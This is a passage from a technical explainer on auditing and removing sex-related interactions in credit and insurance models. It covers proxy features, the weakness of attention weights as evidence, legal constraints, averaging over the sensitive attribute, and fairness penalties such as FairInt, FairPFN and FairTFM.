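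Suppose the bank retrains its network without sex but with occupation. Four fifths of the women and a tenth of the men work in occupations where most workers are women. Part-time work lowers the score by 16 points in those occupations and by 4 in the others. The average penalty is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 4 = 13.6 points for women and 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.2 for men. It is more than twice as large for women, although the network has no column for sex. A tree fitted to the individual responses would split on occupation.

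This difference alone does not prove that occupation is standing in for sex. Part-time work might really predict default better in some occupations, for men and women alike. The second method can help to separate the explanations. The auditor trains a reference model on the same data with sex added, and applies the steps above to it. There are two clear-cut results it could give:

| | Women, mostly female occupations | Men, mostly female occupations | Women, other occupations | Men, other occupations |
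|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation stands in for sex | −20 | −2 | −20 | −2 |
| Occupation itself matters | −16 | −16 | −4 | −4 |

In the first case, the effect of occupation disappears once the model includes sex as an input. In the second, sex adds nothing. Real results will usually fall between these two cases.

One way to build a reference model is with TabDistill, a method from *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* by Jia, Singh and colleagues. It fits a pretrained tabular model to the data, extracts the most important interactions, and uses them to choose the feature pairs for an additive model. An auditor could include sex as a column and see which pairs containing sex the method selects.

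A strong interaction in the reference model reflects a pattern in the data, but the bank's network may not have learned it, so an auditor needs both methods. If the auditor has to estimate sex from names, the difference between the response curves will look too small, as with estimated race in Colorado's draft test.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Attention weights are not a reliable measure of a model's interactions. Later layers can amplify or cancel what passes from one column's vector to another's, and training rewards accurate predictions whether or not the attention weights reflect the interactions.

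Dubbeldam and colleagues tested whether such weights match known relationships. They generated six datasets with ten columns each and chose one column at random as the target. Three datasets follow normal distributions with linear relationships, and three come from artificial causal systems with nonlinear relationships. The researchers knew which pairs of columns in each dataset were linked, meaning that the two columns remain statistically dependent when all the others are held fixed.

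They then trained four networks: FT-Transformer, whose pairwise weights come from attention, and FiGNN, INCE and T2G-Former, which explicitly represent the columns as linked points in a graph. The training sets had 1,000 to 4,000 rows. They extracted each trained network's average weight for every pair of columns and used the AUC to measure how well these weights separated linked pairs from unlinked ones.

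The average was about 0.5 for all four networks, no better than guessing. Results for individual datasets varied more, from 0.33 for FiGNN on one causal dataset to 0.75 for FT-Transformer on another. More data did not help, even with 100,000 rows. BDgraph, a statistical method designed to find such links, reached 0.95 to 1.00 on the normal datasets and 0.59 to 0.84 on the causal ones. (On the dataset where FT-Transformer did best, it beat BDgraph.)

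The networks still predicted well. On the first normal dataset with 1,000 training rows, FT-Transformer explained 79.3% of the variance in the target, compared with 79.9% for BDgraph, but the AUC of FT-Transformer's weights was 0.45. So accurate predictions are no reason to trust a network's weights to identify relationships. Restricting the networks to the true links improved predictions in most cases, especially with little data, with FiGNN the main exception.

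Dubbeldam and colleagues use "interaction" to mean a link between columns rather than a joint effect on the score. In the bank's data, sex and hours are linked because women work part-time more often, and they would still be linked if every flip difference were zero. The study therefore doesn't directly test whether attention reveals sensitive interactions, but it does show that attention weights can fail at a related and arguably simpler task on small, clean datasets. The researchers averaged the weights over layers and attention heads, which could hide some information, although they found no strong evidence that another way of combining them would do better.

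This result matters for methods that infer bias from attention weights or try to remove it by changing them. Chang and colleagues, for example, examined the attention weights between sex and other columns to explain how their repair worked. Their model was not among the four tested, so the result may not apply to it. Still, a lower weight between sex and hours is not enough to show that part-time work now affects men and women equally. Comparing flip differences before and after the repair would show whether it does.

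Even the first step is difficult for pretrained models. Dubbeldam and colleagues left them out because TabPFN processes columns in groups and TabICL adds position information that alters the attention weights, so the attention weights in these models do not correspond simply to pairs of columns.

### Signs of a failed audit

Someone reviewing an audit should be wary if:

- it reports a mean flip difference or a flat partial dependence curve without the spread
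- it reports that switching S never changes a decision, but S is not an input
- it gives H-statistics or attention maps without any effect in points
- it doesn't say whether it measured interactions in log-odds or probabilities, or which applicants it averaged over
- its largest findings involve people who don't exist in the data
- the auditor used the same applicants to find the interaction and to measure it
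- the sample size in its significance tests is the number of retrained networks multiplied by the number of applicants
- it describes an interaction as the cause of a gap, but nobody removed the interaction and measured the gap again
- it found nothing and doesn't say how large an interaction it could have missed

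## Deciding whether to remove an interaction, and how

An auditor can establish that part-time work lowers women's scores by 20 points but does not affect men's. Flip differences alone are not enough to decide whether the bank should remove that interaction.

### The arguments on each side

The main argument for removal is that a bank should treat similar applicants the same way. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, apply this principle to insurance. They argue that two policyholders who differ only in a sensitive feature should pay the same price, even if one of them is hypothetical. By this standard, it is unfair for a woman who works part-time to score 40 if an otherwise identical man scores 60. Dong and Quan prefer this standard to equal group averages, which they think can conflict with pricing by risk.

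The argument for keeping an interaction is that some features mean different things in different groups. Lindholm and colleagues mention the waist-to-hip ratio, which helps predict health but depends on sex, age and race, and among women on the number of children they have had. Suppose that risk rises by one point for every 0.01 above a ratio of 0.80 for women and 0.90 for men. At a ratio of 0.90, a woman should get ten risk points and a man none. A model that has to treat them alike might give both five. If it were trained mostly on men's data, it might give both none, and a hospital that relied on it could overlook a woman who needs treatment. Similarly, the single slope for test results led a bank to reject most of the women it should have selected.

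### Evidence that can settle it

Suppose 94% of applicants with a score of 60 repay, and 86% of those with a score of 40 do. If part-time women repay 94% of the time, the interaction is a mistake and the bank loses nothing by removing it. If they repay 86% of the time, the model's scores for them are accurate on average. Records of about 90 part-time women whose loans have ended would give the bank an 80% chance of detecting the lower rate.

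But a bank that approves only applicants who score above 50 won't have those records, because it refuses every part-time woman. If the model is wrong about them, new data won't correct it. The bank would have to use older records, or approve a small random share of the people it normally refuses.

Accurate predictions can also reproduce unequal treatment. Suppose the bank's staff phone most customers after a missed payment, but send the cases of women who work part-time straight to a collection agency. More of these women will then have a default on record for the same behaviour. The model will learn the interaction from the staff's decisions, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

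Sometimes a permitted feature explains the pattern behind an interaction. If part-time women default more often because more of them have short contracts, adding contract length to the model should shrink the interaction. The model would then also lower the scores of men with short contracts. The case for keeping an interaction is strongest when no such feature explains it, it appears with every random seed, and there is good reason to trust the recorded outcomes.

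The bank should measure how much removing the interaction reduces the model's accuracy for the people concerned. If part-time women are 1% of applicants, the model could misjudge many of them without a visible change in its overall accuracy.

### What the law allows

Even an accurate interaction may be illegal, because it makes a person's score depend on S.

EU Directive 2004/113/EC prohibits insurers from using gender as a rating factor, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* explains. The European Commission published guidelines in 2012, after the Court of Justice ruled on the directive in the Test-Achats case. According to Lindholm and colleagues, the guidelines let insurers use a feature that predicts claims in its own right, even if it is correlated with gender. They also list the waist-to-hip ratio as a usable feature for life and health insurance,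 although an insurer can't interpret it correctly without knowing the customer's sex. So an insurer could charge for a risk that is more common among women, as long as it didn't charge women more than men for the same risk. Robertson and colleagues note that the EU's test for indirect discrimination more generally is whether there is an objective justification and whether the effect is proportionate to it.

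In the United States, the rules differ by sector:

- **Lending.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race and several other characteristics. It allows them to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but they must not give an elderly applicant's age a negative value. An interaction could violate this condition for some older applicants even if age helps older people on average, so the lender should look at individual flip differences.
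- **Hiring.** The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer would find it hard to defend a model with different slopes for men's and women's test results, even if both slopes were accurate.
- **Insurance.** Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 prohibits unfair discrimination based on characteristics that include race, religion, sex and disability. Other states have their own rules.

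US law also distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of S, from disparate impact, which is harming a group through a seemingly neutral rule. An interaction with a recorded S fits most naturally under disparate treatment, and an interaction with a proxy under disparate impact.

### Averaging over S after training

As earlier examples showed, deleting the column for S or forcing its separate term to zero can leave the problem in place. A better option is to train the model with S and then average S out of the predictions. Lindholm and colleagues write the resulting price as

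price(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) × P*(d)

Here μ(x, d) is the model's prediction for someone with permitted features x who belongs to group d, and P*(d) is a fixed weight, usually the group's share of all customers. Deleting S gives nearly the same formula, but the weights depend on x. In the artificial health insurance market, an insurer that deletes sex implicitly gives women's claims a weight of 80% in a smoker's price and 30% in a non-smoker's. With averaging, women's claims have a weight of 45% in everybody's price, so smoking no longer acts as a clue to sex.

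For a non-smoker aged 30, the price becomes 0.45 × 0.592 + 0.55 × 0.335 = 0.451. The same calculation gives the other prices:

| | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged price, non-smoker | 0.451 | 0.405 | 0.575 |
| Averaged price, smoker | 0.469 | 0.424 | 0.595 |
| Smoker surcharge after averaging | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Smoker surcharge after deleting sex | 0.147 | 0.039 | −0.070 |

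The surcharge is now close to the actual effect of smoking at every age, and the discount for smokers aged 65 has disappeared.

Men and women now subsidize each other at different ages. Among non-smokers aged 30, a man pays 34% more than his expected claims and a woman pays 24% less than hers. At 65, the woman pays 21% more and the man pays 13% less. Any rule that charges both sexes the same price has some effect like this if their claims differ.

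Averaging also doesn't equalize the groups' average prices. At age 30, women still pay slightly more than men because more of them smoke. Lindholm and colleagues argue against requiring equal prices across groups, because two insurers with different customers might then have to drop different features. In their earlier example, expected claims equal a feature X₁, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute. A second feature, X₂, has a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute and no effect on expected claims. A price of 0.99X₁ − 0.11X₂ is independent of the protected attribute and has a correlation of 0.99 with the correct price, so their conclusion that the insurer could only charge everyone the same price is too strong. But this price gives customers discounts and surcharges for a feature that doesn't affect their expected claims, which would be hard to explain to them.

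Averaging can also change the overall level of the scores. In the earlier example with 100 bank applicants, it replaces the 20-point penalty for part-time women with a 5-point penalty for all part-timers, which raises the mean score from 56 to 58.25. The level changes when S has a larger or smaller effect on people whose other features suggest that they belong to a particular group. In the insurance market, sex has almost the same effect on smokers as on non-smokers, so the total at age 30 changes by less than 0.1%.

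Lindholm and colleagues mention that one can choose weights that keep the total correct. In the bank example, women would need a weight of 57%, which gives every part-timer a penalty of 11.4 points. Deleting sex produces the same penalty, so this correction would undo the repair. Lowering everyone's score by 2.25 points would restore the mean and keep the repair.

According to Lindholm and colleagues, averaging removes all indirect discrimination, however well the model could have inferred S, but this is true only if μ(x, d) is correct. Averaging does not undo what a network has learned through proxies, and it relies on predictions for combinations of x and d that may never occur.

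#### When S is missing or secret

The method needs S for training, but many insurers have it for only some of their customers. Lindholm and colleagues designed a network for this situation. It receives only the permitted features and outputs two prices, one for women and one for men. In training, only the output for a customer's actual sex counts towards the error. The insurer then averages the two outputs, so it does not need to ask a new customer's sex.

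An extended version of the network can also train on customers whose sex is unknown. It estimates the probability that each customer is a woman, weights the two prices by that probability, and compares the result with the customer's actual claims. With complete data, the extended network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one (a divergence from the true claim rates of 0.00028, compared with 0.00022) but more accurate than boosted trees (0.00052). When sex was missing from many records, the extended network was much more accurate than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records.

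If the insurer is not allowed to hold S at all, a trusted third party can train the models instead. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* has the insurer send its customers' claims and transformed features to a third party that holds only a deliberately noisy version of S. The third party corrects for the noise, trains a model for each group and returns the averaged prices.

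Averaging also works with a pretrained model such as TabPFN. The bank includes S in the example rows, scores each applicant once with each value of S, and averages the results. Robertson and colleagues used this method with equal weights as a baseline, and it removed more of the effect of S than dropping the column did. In their tests, it was the best strategy when S affected the outcome only directly.

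### Forbidding pairs of features

A developer can also prevent the network from combining certain features. In an additive network, this just means leaving out the term for that pair. FICO's *Fighting Bias*, an undated article by the credit-scoring company about its own product, describes a similar procedure for networks with hidden units:

1. Start with an ordinary network and simplify it until each hidden unit has at most two inputs.
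2. Plot the distribution of each unit's output separately for each protected group.
3. If the distributions differ, forbid the unit's pair of inputs and retrain the network.
4. Repeat until no unit has different distributions.

FICO tried this on the Adult census data. Simplifying the network removed gender and race, although FICO had supplied both, and the simplified network predicted about as well as the original. When FICO deliberately skewed the training data further, the simplified network contained units whose outputs differed by race and gender. FICO concedes that simplification alone does not guarantee an unbiased model. It calls the model produced by repeated retraining unbiased, but the article gives no figures for the gaps between groups to support this.

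Comparing distributions between the sexes is a poor test for unequal treatment. A unit that combines hours and job tenure will have different distributions for women and men whenever women work fewer hours, even if the model treats everyone's hours alike. Conversely, in the earlier model with scores of 0.3 and 0.7, half of each sex gets each score, so the two distributions are identical and comparing them would not reveal the unequal treatment.

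The network dropped gender, but that is also not very reassuring, because the family relationship column in Adult is an obvious proxy for it.

### Penalties during training

Developers can instead reduce bias by adding a penalty to the training objective, though this lowers accuracy somewhat. Most studies of such methods measured only whether the gaps between groups shrank. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also scored the interactions, Chang and colleagues looked at attention weights, and Dong and Quan measured how much predictions change with S.

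#### FairInt

The FairInt model of Chang and colleagues pairs a reconstructed S with each of the other columns and outputs a vector for each person. Training minimizes

prediction error + reconstruction error + λ₁ × interaction penalty + λ₂ × prediction penalty

The interaction penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' distributions of these vectors. It measures how much the distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The prediction penalty is the difference between the groups' average cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is a measure of error that is large when a model confidently predicts the wrong outcome. The developer weights the two penalties with λ₁ and λ₂.

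Both penalties can be zero when a model treats groups very differently. Suppose that 80% of men and 20% of women would repay, and the model gives every man a probability of 0.8 and every woman 0.2. The cross-entropy is 0.50 for both groups, so the prediction penalty is zero, but with a threshold of 0.5 the bank approves all the men and none of the women. Like FICO's test, the interaction penalty can miss opposite effects, because they can give both groups the same distribution. It can also shrink when no interaction has changed, because the vectors include a separate term for the reconstructed S.

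Chang and colleagues tested each penalty alone and both together. These are the equalized odds gaps, again with the differences in true and false positive rates added up:

| | Adult | Law School | Bank Marketing | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairInt, no penalties | 0.135 | 0.028 | 0.097 | 0.013 |
| Interaction penalty only | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Prediction penalty only | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
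| Both penalties | 0.053 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Plain MLP, prediction penalty only | 0.055 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.006 |

In FairInt, the interaction penalty alone gave smaller equalized odds gaps than the prediction penalty alone on every dataset except Adult. The prediction penalty alone gave smaller demographic parity gaps on all four datasets. On Bank Marketing, adding the prediction penalty to the interaction penalty did not reduce the equalized odds gap further.

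A developer who needs a model for data like Adult has little reason to choose FairInt, because the plain MLP with a prediction penalty had a higher AUC (0.907 compared with 0.883). Even with both penalties, FairInt had a demographic parity gap of 0.159 on Adult. FairInt compares better on the other three datasets.

#### Random labels for protected attributes

Kokhlikyan and colleagues add artificial rows to the training data. For each real row, they make copies that keep only gender, only race, or both, and replace everything else with a code for "missing". Each copy gets a random label. Training minimizes the ordinary error plus α times the error on these copies, and the results here are for α = 0.5. The two labels are equally likely, so the best prediction for a copy is 0.5. This trains the network to predict 0.5 when it has only gender, race, or both, whatever their values.

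This penalty discourages main effects of gender and race, but an interaction can escape it. The researchers code missing values as −1 and −2. For example, a hidden unit might output max(0, s + x − 1), where s is 1 for women and x is 1 for part-time work. When hours are missing and x is −1, the unit outputs zero for both sexes. It could therefore add no error on the artificial rows and still lower the scores of real part-time women by 20 points.

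In practice the method reduced the gaps, measured here between the highest and lowest rates among all combinations of gender and race. On the law school data, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.55 to 0.28, and the gap in favourable predictions from 0.23 to 0.11. On Adult, they fell from 0.46 to 0.23 and from 0.24 to 0.19. Accuracy fell by one percentage point on each dataset. Part of this improvement doesn't require retraining. On Adult, masking gender and race in the original network reduced the gap in favourable predictions just as much, though not the gap in true positive rates.

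Masking gender and race in the retrained networks changed each gap by at most 0.01. This suggests that the networks no longer relied much on either attribute, although individual predictions could still have changed in opposite directions.

The method also worked better than deletion when the researchers kept the coarser race column in the law school data but did not penalize it. The true positive rate for Black women was 0.90, compared with 0.77 after deletion. It is unclear why the benefit extended to an unpenalized column.

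### Controlling attention

In a standard attention model, penalizing attention weights may achieve little because information about S can bypass the attention step through a residual connection, a shortcut that carries each column's vector around that step. Dong and Quan therefore designed the FCorrTransformer, which has no such shortcut. It represents each column by a single number and computes attention weights directly from products of these numbers.

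To compute the penalty, the method switches the sensitive attribute S to every possible value in each person's row and measures how much the attention weights between S and the other columns change. Training then minimizes the prediction error plus a multiple of the squared changes.

Dong and Quan tested the penalty on a million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real fraud data, with nine age groups as S. About 1.1% of the applications were fraudulent. In the results on the test data, the change in predictions is an average over switches between age groups:

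| | AUC | Change in predictions | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.896 | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.857 |
| FT-Transformer with penalty | 0.895 | 0.065 | 0.090 | 0.857 |
| FCorrTransformer | 0.893 | 0.073 | 0.100 | 0.857 |
| FCorrTransformer with penalty | 0.891 | 0.000 | 0.086 | 0.714 |

The penalty had only a modest effect on FT-Transformer, as one would expect if information bypasses attention. In the redesigned model, switching age no longer changed the predictions, so age as an input had neither a main effect nor interactions. AUC fell slightly.

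The gaps between age groups remained because other columns still differ with age. The large equalized odds gaps of 0.857 and 0.714 are unreliable, though. They match 6/7 and 5/7, so they probably depend on an age group with only seven fraudulent applications.

Results were similar on 235,636 business insurance policies, with the business's credit score as S. Switching the credit score changed the FCorrTransformer's predicted claims by 93 on average without the penalty, and did not change them with it. The penalty also reduced the difference in average predictions between groups from 114 to 59. FT-Transformer with the penalty had a slightly smaller group difference, 53, but switching the credit score still changed its predictions by 56 on average.

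However, a model trained without S would also have a change of exactly zero, and neither comparison includes such a model. The network can satisfy the penalty by giving every age group the same number, which has the same effect as deleting the age column. Dong and Quan show that attention moves away from some features associated with S, which would be an advantage over deletion. To establish that advantage, they would need to compare response curves across age groups in their model and in one trained without age.

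### Pretraining a model to be fair

A bank that uses a pretrained model has no training step where it could add a penalty, so researchers have built fairness into the pretraining instead.

Robertson and colleagues pretrained FairPFN on pairs of synthetic outcomes. They generated a table from an artificial system of causes that included a binary S, then cut every connection leading out of S and generated the outcomes again. The model receives the original table as its examples but has to predict the outcomes from the second version, so it learns to remove all of S's effects from its predictions, including interactions and effects through other features. This is a much stronger standard than Dong and Quan's. If being a woman leads people to work fewer hours, FairPFN should also remove the effect of the shorter hours, which a lender may regard as a legitimate reason for a lower score.

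On 600 synthetic datasets, FairPFN offered one of the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness in 40% of cases. On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of the sensitive attribute S on its predictions was below 0.01. For individuals, the predictions differed by less than 0.05 on the law school data but by up to 0.2 on Adult. The figures for these two datasets depend on the causal diagrams the researchers assumed.

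FairPFN handles only one binary attribute, and the bank has to name it. When the researchers removed the effect of race from the law school predictions, the correlation with sex increased. FairPFN also assumes that no other factor influences this attribute, and it behaves like an ordinary classifier if that assumption is false. With fewer than 250 rows, it sometimes left effects of the attribute of up to 0.2.

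Kenfack and colleagues aim for smaller group gaps instead. To pretrain FairTFM, they pick a random column of each synthetic table as S and add a second output that predicts it. A gradient reversal layer adjusts the rest of the model to make this prediction harder, so the model learns internal vectors that are useful for the main task but contain little information about S. A bank only has to mark the sensitive column in its example rows, and doesn't need S for new applicants.

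The researchers compared several models on their 120 census tasks. The number after FairTFM is the weight on the second output:

| | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.733 | 0.107 | 0.134 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.695 | 0.043 | 0.078 |
| FairTFM-0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
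| FairTFM-10 | 71.1% | 0.743 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| FairTFM-25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

FairTFM-0.7 is as accurate as logistic regression and has clearly smaller gaps. It is four percentage points less accurate than TabPFN-2.5, partly because its network is much smaller. Kenfack and colleagues also compared it on ten tasks with nanoTabPFN, which has the same network size and pretraining data. FairTFM was about as accurate and had smaller gaps. However, on an income task with age as S, classical models trained under a fairness constraint had better combinations of accuracy and equalized odds.

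Kenfack and colleagues could predict S from FairTFM-25's internal vectors with an AUC of only 0.542, close to guessing, compared with 0.746 for nanoTabPFN. A model with so little information about S should have difficulty using proxies in an interaction. But this is an inference, because the study measured overall gaps, not whether part-time work, for example, affects women's scores differently from men's.

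### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | Remedy | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction changes from seed to seed | Retrain, if possible with more data on the smaller group | Flip differences across several new seeds |
| The pattern is real, using S is legal, and removal would harm the group concerned | Keep the interaction and document why | Error rates for the affected subgroup on new outcomes |
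| The recorded outcomes reflect unequal treatment | Correct the outcomes or choose a different target before repairing the model | The new target's accuracy for each group |
| S must not affect individual scores, but is available for training | Train with S and average over it | Response curves by group, and the overall level of scores |
| S is known for only some people | The network with one output per group, followed by averaging | Response curves for the people whose S is known |
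| The developer knows which pair is responsible and can choose the architecture | An additive network without that pair | Whether pairs of permitted features now have the same effect |
| The group gap itself must shrink | A penalty on the predictions, with an interaction penalty if it helps on that data | Both group gaps, accuracy by group, and flip differences if S is an input |
| The model is pretrained and the bank can't change its weights | Average over S, or use FairTFM if the group gap must shrink | Response curves by group with several sets of example rows |
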